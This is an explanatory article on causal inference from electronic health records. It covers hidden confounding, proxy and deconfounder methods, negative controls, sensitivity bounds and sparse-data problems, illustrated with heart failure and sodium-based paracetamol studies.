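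An emulation and a trial can both be right and still disagree, because trials often exclude older people and those with several illnesses, and a drug may work differently in them. On average, the emulations that Wang and colleagues reviewed had patients 2.5 years older than those in the matching trials. In their exploratory analysis, imbalances in baseline characteristics were associated with poorer agreement.

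Fan and colleagues limited this problem by restricting ages to fit the trials (40 to 80 for beta-blockers and 35 to 85 for digoxin), but other differences remained. The digoxin trial evidence dates from 1997, and heart failure treatment has changed since. In the digoxin cohort, 82% of patients who started the drug were already taking a beta-blocker, which was not yet routine at the time of the trial. Digoxin might conceivably be more dangerous in combination with newer treatments.

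DIGIT-HF, a trial published in 2025, makes this less likely. It tested digitoxin, a close relative of digoxin, in patients with the same type of heart failure. The hazard ratio for death was 0.86, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.07. This leaves some doubt about whether digitoxin saves lives, but it does not support the increase in deaths of 28% or more that every method estimated for digoxin.

Heart rhythm doesn't explain the gap either. The original digoxin trial recruited its main group from patients with a normal rhythm, whereas most people who start digoxin in practice have atrial fibrillation. If that difference caused the gap, the estimates for patients without atrial fibrillation should have been closer to the trial's, but they were further away.

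For a difference in patients to explain the beta-blocker result, the clinic patients would have to be very unlike the trial patients. Suppose half of them responded as people did in the trials, with a relative risk of 0.69, and both halves had the same baseline risk. The drug would then have to raise the risk of death in the other half by 63% to produce Targeted-BEHRT's overall estimate of 1.16. More probably, the people who started beta-blockers were already at higher risk than their records showed. They were slightly younger than the controls and had less lung disease, but more of them (67% compared with 52%) were taking diuretics, which relieve the fluid retention that heart failure causes.

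## Why does confounding survive the adjustment, and what can reveal it?

An estimate from health records may disagree with a trial because of the study design, the choice of confounders or the statistical model. Doutreligne and colleagues varied all three in their study of albumin for sepsis. Randomised trials had found that adding albumin to the usual fluids made no clear difference to deaths within 28 days (odds ratio 0.93, 0.80–1.08), so the researchers could see which choices moved their estimate away from that result.

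Their data covered 18,421 intensive care patients, 3,559 of whom received albumin in their first 24 hours. When the researchers allowed more than 24 hours for treatment to start, immortal time bias made albumin look markedly more effective. This error comes from the study design, so it would remain even if the records held every confounder.

Leaving biological measurements out of the confounders, or adjusting only for social and demographic characteristics, also caused sizeable bias, but leaving out the other drugs that patients received made little difference. The choice of model mattered too, and random forests came closer to the trial results than logistic regression did. A plausible but imperfect choice at any of the three steps shifted the estimate by a similar amount.

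Errors from different steps can cancel out. The albumin patients were sicker, so leaving out measures of illness should make albumin look worse, while a long treatment window makes it look better. An analysis with both flaws might match the trial results by chance. For the same reason, results for one treatment with no average effect are weak evidence that random forests are the better model in general.

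Unlike GPs, intensive care staff constantly measure how ill a patient is. The heart failure study avoided the timing error and tried four methods of adjustment, so missing confounders are the most likely reason it failed.

### Severity and frailty that nobody codes

Doctors grade heart failure with the New York Heart Association classification, which runs from no symptoms during ordinary activity to symptoms at rest. *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* left this grade out because it was missing for over 95% of patients. Heart rate, which digoxin slows, was missing for 52% of the entries in the digoxin analysis. Doctors evidently consider heart rate when prescribing digoxin, since people starting it averaged 83 beats a minute, compared with 71 among the controls.

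The researchers expected other routine entries in the record to reflect severity, but all four methods failed, which suggests that those entries did not capture enough of it.

Unrecorded frailty can push an estimate the other way. A GP may decide against a preventive drug for a patient who looks close to death. If nothing in the codes reflects that impression, the untreated group will contain more dying patients than the analyst can see, and the drug will seem to save lives.

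### What the rest of the record can reveal

The Oxford researchers argue that a network given the whole record can adjust for "latent" confounders, which nobody recorded directly. This could work in the earlier example of 2,000 patients, where the drug's true relative risk is 0.80 but the estimate rises to 1.37 when half of the severe patients have no code for their severity.

Suppose now that the record can contain several signs of severity, such as a home visit, a certain prescription or a hospital letter. Each sign appears in half of the severe patients and in none of the mild ones. The signs occur independently of each other, of the treatment and of whether the patient later dies. An analyst who counts anyone with at least one sign as severe would get these results:

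| Possible signs | Severe patients with no sign | Adjusted relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.37 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.86 |
| Severity fully recorded | 0% | 0.80 |

Adjusting for more signs brings the estimate closer to the truth, which is a good reason to use a long record and a model that can combine many codes. But even with three signs, a drug that prevents a fifth of deaths appears to have no effect.

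The benefit also depends on the signs being independent. If half of the severe patients never consult a doctor, their records will contain no home visit, prescription or letter, and the estimate will stay at 1.37 however many signs the analyst adds.

In the simulations by Rao and colleagues, Targeted-BEHRT likewise removed much, but not all, of the hidden confounding, even when the hidden confounder was sex, which affects many entries in a medical record. The claim about latent confounders therefore holds for those that leave enough traces in the record before treatment starts. Feuerriegel and colleagues stress that, for the rest, the network needs the same assumption as any other method.

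### Modelling the hidden confounder

Researchers can also treat the signs as proxies, or imperfect measurements, and estimate how imperfect they are. According to the survey *Deep Causal Learning* (2022), methods called proximal inference can identify a treatment's effect despite unobserved confounders if the set of measured proxies is rich enough.

In the example, two signs are enough to correct the estimate. Suppose the analyst finds that half of the patients with sign B also have sign A. If the signs are independent among severe patients, and mild patients never have them, then half of all severe patients have sign A. The 400 treated patients with sign A, 80 of whom died, therefore represent 800 treated severe patients and 160 deaths. Doubling the untreated figures too recovers the whole original table and the correct relative risk of 0.80, even though many severe patients have neither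 sign.

The calculation goes wrong if the signs are not independent. Suppose that both depend on how often a patient sees the GP, so that 80% of the patients with sign B also have sign A. The analyst would conclude that A identifies 80% of severe patients, when it actually identifies half, and would calculate a relative risk of 1.26. The analyst could not detect this mistake from the counts of A and B.

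*Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos et al., 2017) introduced CEVAE, a neural version of this idea. CEVAE assumes that a hidden variable Z influences the treatment, the outcome and the proxies. It uses a variational autoencoder to learn a probability distribution for Z from the data, then estimates the treatment's effect adjusted for Z. In principle, this lets an analyst use many noisy proxies without specifying how each one relates to the confounder.

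The autoencoder learns to reproduce the recorded data, but different hidden variables can reproduce the same data. In the example, when severity is not recorded, 16.8% of treated patients die and 9.0% of untreated ones. Both a harmful drug with no confounding and a helpful drug that doctors give mainly to severely ill patients would produce those figures, so a model can fit them perfectly and still get the drug's effect wrong.

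In *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, Rissanen and Marttinen (2021) tested CEVAE on several artificial and real-world datasets. It seemed to work reliably in some simple cases, but it did not estimate the effect correctly when they misspecified the hidden variable or when the data had a complex distribution, although complex data were the original reason for using a neural network. They also point out that causal effects are not identifiable in general when some variables are hidden, so more data would not necessarily help.

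The medical deconfounder uses prescriptions as the proxies. *The Medical Deconfounder* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of body mass index (BMI) in people with diabetes. Weight affects both blood sugar and the choice of drugs, but doctors don't record it at every visit. A patient who takes a weight-loss drug as well as a diabetes drug probably has a high BMI, so the combination of drugs can partly replace the missing measurement.

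The method first fits a factor model, which explains many prescriptions by a few hidden variables. To check the fit, the researchers hold out some of each patient's prescriptions and see how well the model predicts them. They then use the hidden variables as a "substitute confounder" in a regression of the outcome on all the drugs. In two simulated datasets, this came closer to the truth than methods that did not try to adjust for unobserved confounders, but that is a fairly weak test.

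Zhang and colleagues assume that no unobserved variable affects the outcome and only one of the drugs. Prescribing can easily violate this assumption. ACE inhibitors sometimes cause a cough, so a GP may avoid them in a patient who is already coughing, without changing any other prescription. If the cough is an early sign of lung cancer and the GP doesn't record it, ACE inhibitors will seem to protect against lung cancer. The check on hidden prescriptions can't detect this, because it tests how well the model predicts prescribing and does not involve the outcome.

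Another difficulty is that the method calculates the substitute confounder from the drugs patients take. The adjustment depends on comparing patients who have the same value of this confounder but take different drugs, and the more precisely the drugs determine the value, the fewer such patients there are.

### Information the network discards

An estimate can fail to account for a confounder even when the health record contains it. *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) analyses the effect of losing information in the representation of a network such as TARNet.

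If the network's representation drops a characteristic that affects only the outcome, the estimated effect becomes less individual, because it now describes a broader group of patients, but it isn't biased. Dropping a confounder biases the estimate, even with unlimited data. Suppose that doctors avoid a drug in patients with severe kidney disease but not in those with mild disease. If the network gives both groups the same representation, it can no longer adjust for the difference between them.

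The representation can lose confounders because it is too small. It can also lose them in networks such as counterfactual regression, which penalise differences between the treated and untreated groups. Confounders are among the characteristics on which the groups differ, so a strong penalty tends to make the network remove them. The theory behind these networks assumes that the representation is reversible, meaning that every original characteristic can be reconstructed from it, but Melnychuk and colleagues note that most of the networks do not enforce this.

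Targeted-BEHRT condenses up to 200 coded events into a representation of 150 numbers. Its propensity head and fill-in tasks make this representation more likely to retain confounders, but they don't guarantee it.

### Variables that make the bias worse

Adjusting for some variables in the record increases the bias. Instruments are one example. An instrument affects the treatment and is connected to the outcome only through the treatment. A practice's prescribing habits can be an instrument if its patients and the rest of its care are the same as elsewhere.

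In the 2,000-patient example, suppose that nobody has recorded severity and that half of each severity group attends "eager" practices, which prescribe the drug more readily:

| Share of patients given the drug | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Eager practices | 95% | 35% |
| Reluctant practices | 65% | 5% |

Overall, 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones still receive the drug, so the unadjusted relative risk stays at 1.87. Adjusting for the type of practice raises it to 2.05, further from the true value of 0.80.

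Eager practices treat nearly all of their severe patients, so 93% of their untreated patients are mild, compared with 80% of untreated patients overall. In reluctant practices, 93% of treated patients are severe. Comparing patients within the same type of practice removes variation in treatment that had nothing to do with severity, so severity accounts for more of the variation that remains.

This matters for networks with a propensity head, because training rewards them for keeping anything that predicts treatment, whether it is a confounder or an instrument. In the heart failure study, Targeted-BEHRT's propensity scores separated treated from untreated patients more sharply than those from logistic regression. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the network used additional information from the record. If some of that information came from instruments, it could have increased the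 bias, which might help explain why the network's estimates were no closer to the trial results, but the study did not test this.

Adjusting for variables that the treatment affects is also risky. Feuerriegel and colleagues describe a doctor who advises a patient to stop smoking and wants to know how quitting would change the patient's risk of diabetes. A model that includes both smoking and BMI might change the smoking status but leave BMI unchanged. Quitting also affects weight, so the model would miss part of the effect. A variable on the path from treatment to outcome, like BMI here, is called a mediator.

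A collider is a variable that both the treatment and the outcome affect, or that their causes affect. Suppose a drug causes falls that lead to hospital admission, frailty also leads to admission, and an analyst studies only admitted patients. The patients not taking the drug were admitted for some other reason, often frailty, so they are more likely to die and the drug looks protective.

Targeted-BEHRT uses only entries from before the treatment, which excludes mediators and most colliders. Rao acknowledges an exception called the M-structure. For example, a GP's general caution may affect both prescribing and the decision to order a chest X-ray, while an unrecorded lung problem may both lead to an X-ray and affect survival. Among patients who had an X-ray, those with less cautious GPs are more likely to have the lung problem. Adjusting for X-rays therefore creates a link between prescribing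 and survival. Rao considers such structures uncommon in real data and cites research suggesting that omitting confounders does more harm. Melnychuk and colleagues also describe this bias as mostly theoretical.

### The paracetamol study

Using only earlier entries causes its own problem when doctors record a confounder late. The clearest example is a study from Rao's thesis. *Sodium-based paracetamol* (Rao, Nazarzadeh and colleagues, 2023) later reported the same study with slightly different figures.

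Some paracetamol tablets fizz in water because they contain sodium bicarbonate. Earlier research on British records had linked these tablets to about 1.5 times the rate of cardiovascular disease and about twice the rate of death seen with ordinary paracetamol. The apparent explanation was that sodium raises blood pressure, but in that case we would expect the link with cardiovascular disease to be stronger than the link with death from any cause.

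The Oxford researchers repeated the study with 475,442 CPRD patients aged 60 to 90 who received their first paracetamol prescription between 2000 and 2014 and had no earlier cancer or major cardiovascular disease. Of these, 14,462 received a sodium-based form and 460,980 an ordinary one. Follow-up lasted a year, but the typical prescription covered only about two weeks.

Targeted-BEHRT found no difference in blood pressure and no clear difference in cardiovascular disease, with a relative risk of 1.03 (0.91–1.16). For death, it estimated a relative risk of 1.46. This was well below the 2.36 from a conventional model with 52 variables, but still implausibly large for two weeks of effervescent tablets.

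Part of the network's advantage came simply from having the diagnosis codes for dementia, which raises the risk of death. Before the first prescription, 6.8% of the sodium group had a dementia diagnosis, compared with 2.2% of the other group. Dementia was missing from the earlier studies' lists of more than 50 variables and from the conventional model. The network had the codes without anyone having to choose them, but a regression could have used them too if someone had thought to include them.

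To explain the remaining excess, the researchers looked at diagnoses that doctors recorded after the first prescription. They ranked them by how much more common they were in the sodium group. The top ten included these:

| Diagnosis after first prescription | Ordinary paracetamol | Sodium-based | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of the oesophagus | 0.15% | 0.85% | 5.8 |
| Lung inflammation from inhaled food or liquid | 0.24% | 1.40% | 5.8 |
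| Difficulty swallowing | 0.40% | 1.70% | 4.2 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.75% | 3.08% | 4.1 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.13% | 0.50% | 3.9 |

All ten were causes or consequences of difficulty swallowing, or conditions that often accompany it. People who can't swallow a tablet need paracetamol that dissolves, and many of the diseases that make swallowing difficult are also deadly. The doctor knew about the problem when choosing the dissolvable tablet, but the diagnosis appeared in the record later or not at all. Rao notes that patients may be embarrassed to mention difficulty swallowing, and that doctors often record it as secondary to a more serious illness.

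The researchers then added these diagnoses to the network by hand:

| Analysis | Relative risk of death |
|---|---|
| Conventional model | 2.36 (2.29–2.42) |
| Targeted-BEHRT | 1.46 (1.40–1.52) |
| With difficulty swallowing added | 1.40 (1.33–1.47) |
| With all ten diagnoses added | 1.27 (1.22–1.33) |
| With all ten, excluding deaths in the first five months | 1.08 (1.01–1.16) |

Adding the code for difficulty swallowing made little difference, perhaps because few patients with the problem have the code, or because the underlying diseases are more dangerous than the symptom. The reduction from 1.46 to 1.40 may not be entirely due to that code, since the researchers also included hospital diagnoses in the network's inputs for these later analyses.

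The final figure of 1.08 also needs caution. If the diagnoses were mediators, adjusting for them would remove part of a real effect. Rao's thesis discusses this possibility, but the published paper describes it as much less plausible than late recording, and two weeks of paracetamol is an unlikely cause of multiple sclerosis. Inhaling food is a harder case because it often happens shortly before death, so adjusting for it comes close to adjusting for the outcome. Excluding early deaths removes people who were already dying at the start, but would also hide any harm the tablets caused quickly.

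An analysis of people with at least two prescriptions, followed for five years, gave similar results. The relative risk of death was 1.18, and it fell to 1.07 (1.03–1.12) after the researchers added the late diagnoses.

The study is good evidence that confounding explains most of the excess deaths, but poor evidence about whether a small real effect remains. Even with each patient's full history of primary-care diagnoses and prescriptions before treatment, the network could not infer the swallowing problem well enough to adjust for it. People had to notice that the result was implausible, recognise what the ten diagnoses had in common and break the usual rule against adjusting for events after treatment began. Rao calls data-driven modelling without specialist supervision "a dangerous approach".

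The researchers investigated the result because it surprised them. If theory had predicted more deaths from sodium-based paracetamol, they might have taken a relative risk of 1.46 with a narrow interval as confirmation.

### Negative controls and calibration

One way to test for hidden confounding is to use a negative-control outcome, which the treatment can't plausibly affect but which shares its confounders with the outcome of interest. Any apparent effect on it must come from bias or chance. In the paracetamol study, cancer of the oesophagus was an unplanned negative control. It was 5.3 times as common in the sodium group even after adjustment for age, smoking and several other characteristics, which showed that the groups differed in some important way from the start.

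A negative-control treatment, such as digoxin in the heart failure study, is one that should not affect the outcome, so an estimated effect suggests confounding. Ideally, doctors prescribe it for reasons similar to those for the treatment being studied. A positive control, such as beta-blockers in that study, has a known effect, so it can reveal whether a method pulls every estimate towards no effect.

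It is hard to find a negative control with the same confounders as the effect being studied. Ingrown toenails would make a poor control outcome for a study of deaths, because the frailty that distorts the death rate may not affect toenails. Failing a negative control is therefore stronger evidence of bias than passing one is evidence against it. Targeted-BEHRT passed most of its tests on blood pressure drugs and cancer, but anyone who had relied on those tests as negative controls would have been wrongly reassured about its estimate for digoxin and death.

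Empirical calibration uses many negative controls to correct a new estimate. The analyst applies the same method to, say, 50 treatments or outcomes with no true effect, and measures how far the results lie from 1.0 on a logarithmic scale. The average of these distances gives the typical bias, and their spread, after allowing for chance, shows how much the bias varies between controls. The analyst then subtracts the average bias from the new estimate and widens its confidence interval to include the spread.

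Suppose, as an invented example, that the controls had an average relative risk of 1.25 and a spread of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. The paracetamol estimate of 1.46 would become 1.46/1.25 = 1.17. Its interval would widen from 1.40–1.52 to about 0.79–1.73 because it would also reflect uncertainty about the bias.

Calibration assumes that the new estimate has the same kind of bias as the controls. Under that assumption, using digoxin alone to correct the beta-blocker estimates in heart failure would change Targeted-BEHRT's 1.16 to about 0.80 and the weighting estimate from 1.18 to about 0.51, compared with 0.69 in the trials. Both corrected figures point in the right direction, but they differ widely, and a single control cannot show which is better. A larger set of controls would show how much the bias varies, but it would still miss a confounder specific to the treatment under study.

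Doutreligne and colleagues recommend a "vibration analysis", which repeats a study with different reasonable designs, confounders and models to show how much the result depends on the analyst's decisions. It can't reveal an error that every version shares, as when all four methods made digoxin look harmful.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

A sensitivity analysis estimates how much hidden confounding would be needed to change a conclusion. Rao did a simple one for the paracetamol estimate of 1.27. A hypothetical neurological condition could explain that estimate entirely if it multiplied the risk of death by 4.5 and affected 15% of the sodium group and 5% of the other group.

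A more general approach sets a limit, called Γ (gamma), on how far the hidden confounders can change the odds of treatment:

1/Γ ≤ (true odds of treatment) / (odds estimated from the record) ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. For a larger Γ, the analyst calculates the lowest and highest effects consistent with the data and reports this range instead of a single number.

In the 2,000-patient example without severity, everyone has an estimated propensity score of 0.5, so the odds are 1. Suppose Γ is 4. A patient's true score could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and the correct weight for that patient anywhere from 5 to 1.25. Giving all 168 treated patients who died the lowest weight makes the risk with treatment 168 × 1.25 / 2,000 = 10.5%. Giving them all the highest weight makes it 42%. For untreated patients the same calculation gives 5.6% and 22.5%. Combining the extremes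 produces the range for the relative risk:

| Γ | Range for the relative risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 |
| 1.5 | 1.24–2.80 |
| 2 | 0.93–3.73 |
| 4 | 0.47–7.47 |

The correct value of Γ here is 4, because severe patients have true odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and mild ones 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. At that value the range includes the true relative risk of 0.80, but it is too wide to guide treatment. At Γ = 2 the range is narrower but excludes 0.80. No one can tell from the data which value is right, so someone with clinical knowledge has to judge how strongly the unrecorded factors influence prescribing.

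Neural versions of this analysis can calculate a separate range for each kind of patient, which helps when the strength of the evidence varies between patients. They still need a value for Γ if the confounder is missing from the record.

Melnychuk and colleagues found a case where Γ can be estimated from the data. When a network discards information from the record, the analyst still has the original. The analyst can train one propensity model on the full set of characteristics and another on the network's representation, then estimate Γ from the difference between the two. If the resulting range for a patient's treatment effect includes zero, the method defers the decision rather than recommending for or against treatment.

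In an artificial dataset with a one-number representation, TARNet made the wrong treatment decision for 31% of patients. With the ranges, the error rate was 18% among patients for whom the method made a decision. On a standard infant health dataset with a five-number representation, the ranges reduced the error rate from about 3% to 0.5%. Some of this improvement is expected because the method can leave the hardest cases undecided. For one network with a strong balancing penalty, the ranges raised the error rate in most of the infant health tests. The ranges can also be wider than necessary, because they grow when a network discards an instrument, even though discarding it does no harm.

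This check detects only confounders in the record that the network has lost. If the record in the 2,000-patient example did not include severity, the full record and the representation would both give every patient a propensity score of 0.5. Γ would then be estimated at 1, and the range would shrink to a single value, 1.87.

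## What goes wrong when patients, events or measurements are few?

Even when health records contain every confounder, there may be too little data to adjust for them. A database of millions of people can contain few patients with the disease being studied, few deaths among those patients, few treated patients of a particular type, or few measurements of each person. These shortages often occur together, but they cause different errors, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

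### Fewer patients

Rao and colleagues tested how Targeted-BEHRT performs on small samples by repeating one of their simulations on random samples of 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the data, and on the full data. They used the simulation with the strongest confounding by cardiometabolic disease, where the true relative risk was 3.178. Its two drug groups contain 150,567 patients, so a 2.5% sample would have about 3,800. If they first made the groups equal in size, as their appendix suggests, the sample would have only about 1,100.

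Targeted-BEHRT had the smallest error at every sample size, though its lead over Dragonnet with CV-TMLE was modest. The errors of these two networks stayed fairly stable as the sample shrank, while TARNet's grew, with or without the fill-in tasks. These tasks reduced TARNet's error at every size, but in the smaller samples it was still larger than that of Dragonnet with CV-TMLE.

Rao and colleagues conclude that CV-TMLE matters more than the fill-in tasks when data are limited. That is plausible, because CV-TMLE corrects the estimate using errors on patients outside the training data, and a network trained on few patients makes more of those errors. But Dragonnet also has a propensity head, which TARNet lacks, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the stability came from the correction. On the full data for this simulation, the correction made Dragonnet's estimate worse, changing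 it from 3.12 to 2.92 in Rao's thesis.

Rao also observed that the networks' errors began to converge as the sample grew, and expected TARNet to catch up in theory. On the full dataset, TARNet's error was still 0.72, against 0.05 for Targeted-BEHRT. A shortage of patients is unlikely to explain a gap that large. TARNet probably failed to reconstruct the hidden confounder from the rest of the record.

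The subsample tests included no regression, so they don't show that a network is the better choice for a small study. All the networks also started from weights pre-trained on 6.8 million patients. A hospital with 4,000 patients and no access to such weights would be in a much weaker position. The simulations by Weckstein and colleagues provide better evidence for pre-training. Two pre-trained networks had little bias with 1,200 patients, but they read ordinary tables, not medical histories.

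### Few events

The precision of a relative risk depends more on the number of events than on the number of patients. In the cancer study, 1,709 of the patients who started an angiotensin receptor blocker developed cancer. A 2.5% sample of everyone who started that drug would have about 550 patients and 43 cancers, and a 2.5% sample of the calcium channel blocker group would have 256 cancers. If the relative risk between these two samples were 1.0, its 95% interval would be roughly 0.73 to 1.37, which is wide enough to include all four crude ratios in the study (0.92 to 1.19).

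Few events can also bias a ratio, an error known as sparse-data bias. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a study follows 500 treated and 500 untreated patients who each have a 1% risk of death. We would expect five deaths in each group, giving a relative risk of 1.0. If five treated patients die but only two untreated patients do, the relative risk rises to 2.5. If eight untreated patients die instead, it falls only to 0.63. Over many such studies, the average estimate would be about 1.3, leaving out the few with no untreated deaths, where the ratio is undefined. With 50 expected deaths per group, the average would be 1.02.

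Adjustment can make the problem worse by spreading the same events over more variables. In an extreme case, an analyst matches each treated patient with a similar untreated one and fits a logistic regression with a separate baseline term for every pair. If the drug doubles the odds of death, then among pairs with exactly one death, the treated patient is the one who died in two thirds. The regression nevertheless estimates an odds ratio of 4, the square of the right answer. Recruiting more pairs doesn't help, because each one brings another term to estimate. (Conditional logistic regression, which eliminates the baseline terms, gives 2.)

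Regularisation, which makes extreme estimates less likely, can reduce this bias. A crude version for the 500-patient study is to add one imaginary death to the untreated group before dividing, which lowers the average estimate from about 1.3 to 0.99. In a regression, the analyst instead penalises large coefficients. But the penalty can also shrink a confounder's coefficient, leaving some confounding. In the earlier example of 2,000 patients, a penalty heavy enough to remove severity from the model would bring back the misleading relative risk of 1.87.

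The Oxford simulations provide little evidence on whether penalties help when data are scarce. Penalties hardly changed the errors of logistic regression, but the models had about 40 variables and were fitted to many thousands of patients, so there was little instability to correct.

### Few comparable patients

A study can have thousands of treated patients but very few of a particular type. In an invented population of 10,000, 1,000 patients are frail. Doctors give a drug to only 1% of the frail patients and to half of the others. The drug raises the risk of death from 30% to 40% in the frail but lowers it from 10% to 8% in the others. If everyone took it, 11.2% would die, compared with 12% if nobody did, so the true relative risk is 0.93.

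Only ten frail patients received the drug. Each had a propensity score of 0.01 and so counts as 100 patients, and together they represent all 1,000. On average four of them will die, but every death above or below that number changes the weighted total by 100. If we take all the other risks as known, the results are:

| Deaths among the ten | Estimated risk with the drug | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
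| 2 | 9.2% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 11.2% | 0.93 |
| 6 | 13.2% | 1.10 |

Chance alone would produce two or fewer deaths, or six or more, about a third of the time. A common measure of effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By that measure, the 4,510 people who took the drug are equivalent to only about 850 equally weighted people.

Extreme weights also magnify small mistakes in the propensity score. If the model estimates a score of 0.005 for the frail patients when the true score is 0.01, their weights double from 100 to 200. An error of the same size in a score of 0.5 changes the weight by about 1%.

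The usual response is trimming, which means excluding patients with extreme scores. *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (Klaassen, Rabenseifner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as reducing variance but increasing bias. The lower cut-off of 0.03 that Rao and colleagues used would remove every frail patient from the example. The estimate would then vary much less and would centre on 0.80, which is correct for the 9,000 patients who remain. But a doctor who applied it to a frail patient would be prescribing a drug that raises that patient's risk of death by a third.

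An analyst who doesn't trim can rely on the outcome model, which predicts how the drug would affect frail patients partly from how it affected everyone else. In the example, the model could extrapolate a benefit to the people the drug harms. Extrapolation can also succeed, as in the heart failure simulation, where Targeted-BEHRT's estimate was close to the truth even though its propensity scores clustered near 0 and 1.

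### When better prediction leaves fewer comparisons

A long medical record makes it more likely that the analyst has the confounders. It also makes treatment easier to predict, which weakens overlap. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, derive a limit on how many patients can survive trimming:

Share kept ≤ (1 − accuracy) / cut-off

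Accuracy here is the share of patients whose treatment the best possible model would guess correctly. If accuracy is 98% and the analyst keeps only patients with scores between 0.1 and 0.9, the model's guesses for those patients are wrong at least 10% of the time. Only 2% of all guesses are wrong, so the patients kept can make up at most 20% of the total. If the recorded characteristics allowed only 90% accuracy, this limit would rise to 100%, and the formula would no longer restrict how many patients could be kept.

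That doesn't make the shorter record better. If the extra information is a confounder, the patients lost from the comparison only looked comparable without it. If it is an instrument, such as a practice's prescribing habits, adjusting for it removes useful comparisons without reducing confounding. D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for methods that remove information about treatment while preserving the confounders.

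D'Amour and colleagues point out that trimming generally changes which effect the study estimates, unless the analyst makes a further assumption, such as that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. The more patients the analyst has to drop because the network is accurate, the more the estimate relies on that assumption.

Treated and untreated patients sometimes appear not to overlap when they actually do. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that estimated propensity scores in a finite sample can lie very close to 0 or 1 even when the true scores do not. A flexible network can produce such estimates by memorising who received treatment, as one of Weckstein and colleagues' pre-trained networks did without cross-fitting.

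Cross-fitting guards against this but leaves less data to train each model. With 100 treated patients and five folds, each model is trained on only 80 of them. Klaassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a further split, to set aside data for calibrating the scores, made estimates unstable in small samples.

A propensity score is calibrated if, for example, 10% of the patients with a score of 0.1 received the treatment. In Klaassen and colleagues' simulations, recalibrating the scores made weighted estimates less variable, even in small samples, and was especially useful for flexible methods such as boosted trees. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) found that the gain was larger when patients' characteristics had more influence on who was treated. Calibration can correct a score that is too close to 0 or 1, but a treated patient whose true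 score is 0.01 still has a weight of 100.

### Rare treatment in the heart failure study

*Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* had about 51 control entries for each treated one in its beta-blocker analysis and about 382 in its digoxin analysis. A network could reach 98% accuracy on the beta-blocker data by predicting that nobody starts the drug.

Fan and colleagues therefore gave Targeted-BEHRT 20 randomly chosen controls for each treated patient. This discards most of the controls but loses little precision. If the entries were independent and the groups had similar death rates, using all 51 controls per treated patient would narrow the beta-blocker interval by only about 1.5%, because its width depends mainly on the number of treated patients.

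Discarding controls does change the propensity scores. An average digoxin entry had a 0.26% chance of treatment in the full cohort but a 4.8% chance in the subsample, which would reduce its weight if treated from 383 to 21. Ballinari (2024), in *Calibrating doubly-robust estimators with unbalanced treatment assignment*, uses a formula to convert the scores back:

Full-cohort score = γs / (γs + 1 − s)

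Here s is the score in the subsample and γ is the share of controls kept, which was 5.2% for digoxin. An analyst who uses only the subsample doesn't need the conversion, but the resulting estimate describes a population with a larger share of treated patients. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that subsampling gave their network a slightly different target population from that of the other methods.

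Ballinari's method trains the propensity model on the treated people and about one control for each, corrects the scores for the controls left out, and then uses everyone for the final estimate. He tested it with random forests on artificial data and on records of unemployed people in Switzerland, in samples of 2,000 to 8,000 with 2.5% to 10% treated. It gave the least variable estimates in every setting, with about the same bias as the other methods. The advantage shrank in larger and more balanced samples, and on the artificial data two simpler adjustments were slightly more accurate overall once at least 400 people were treated. Fan's cohorts had thousands of treated entries, so a shortage of treated people is unlikely to explain their results.

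Fixed limits on propensity scores can cause problems when treatment is this rare. For TMLE, Fan and colleagues raised any score below 0.025 to 0.025. The average score was 0.019 in the beta-blocker cohort and 0.0026 in the digoxin cohort. If the limit applied to scores on that scale, it would have raised most of the digoxin scores to the same value. TMLE would then have lost much of its information about who was likely to receive the drug, and its estimate would have depended mainly on the outcome model. This might help explain why TMLE's interval for digoxin, 1.25–1.30, was so much narrower than the unadjusted 1.92–2.20.

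### Few or irregular measurements

A patient can be in the database for years without the measurement that an analyst needs. These are the shares of entries in the heart failure study with no recorded value:

| Measurement | Beta-blocker cohort | Digoxin cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 58.0% | 51.9% |
| Body mass index | 26.8% | 25.6% |
| HDL cholesterol | 25.6% | 21.4% |
| Smoking status | 16.1% | 15.3% |
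| Kidney function | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 7.1% | 3.3% |

Missing measurements also affected who could enter the study. Most patients had no recorded ejection fraction, so Fan and colleagues selected patients mainly by diagnosis codes that specify reduced ejection fraction, which capture only about 10% of people with heart failure.

For the statistical methods, multiple imputation filled the gaps. It predicts each missing value from the patient's other data, adds random variation, and repeats this to produce several complete datasets, five in this case. The analyst runs the study on each one and combines the results. The standard version assumes, for example, that patients with a missing heart rate have similar heart rates to patients with a recorded one and otherwise the same data.

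Doctors can break that assumption by measuring sicker patients more often, which is called informative recording. Suppose two groups of patients have identical codes, but the GP measures heart rate only in the group that looks unwell. The measured patients average 85 beats a minute, and the others would have averaged 70. Imputation would give the unmeasured patients about 85 too, hiding the difference in illness that the analyst wanted to adjust for.

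Ghosheh, Gögl and Zhu review methods for records that change over time in *A Perspective on Individualized Treatment Effects Estimation from Time-series Health Data*. They list irregular sampling and missing data among the unsolved problems. They warn that imputation often ignores the causal structure of the data and could bias the estimated effects, but they do not measure that bias.

Targeted-BEHRT's input sequence includes only the blood pressure readings that were taken, so the network needs no imputed values for missing readings and can also learn from how often readings occur. Ten readings in a year may indicate that a GP was concerned, even if all ten are normal. They may instead reflect a patient who likes to visit the doctor, and the network has no label to distinguish the two.

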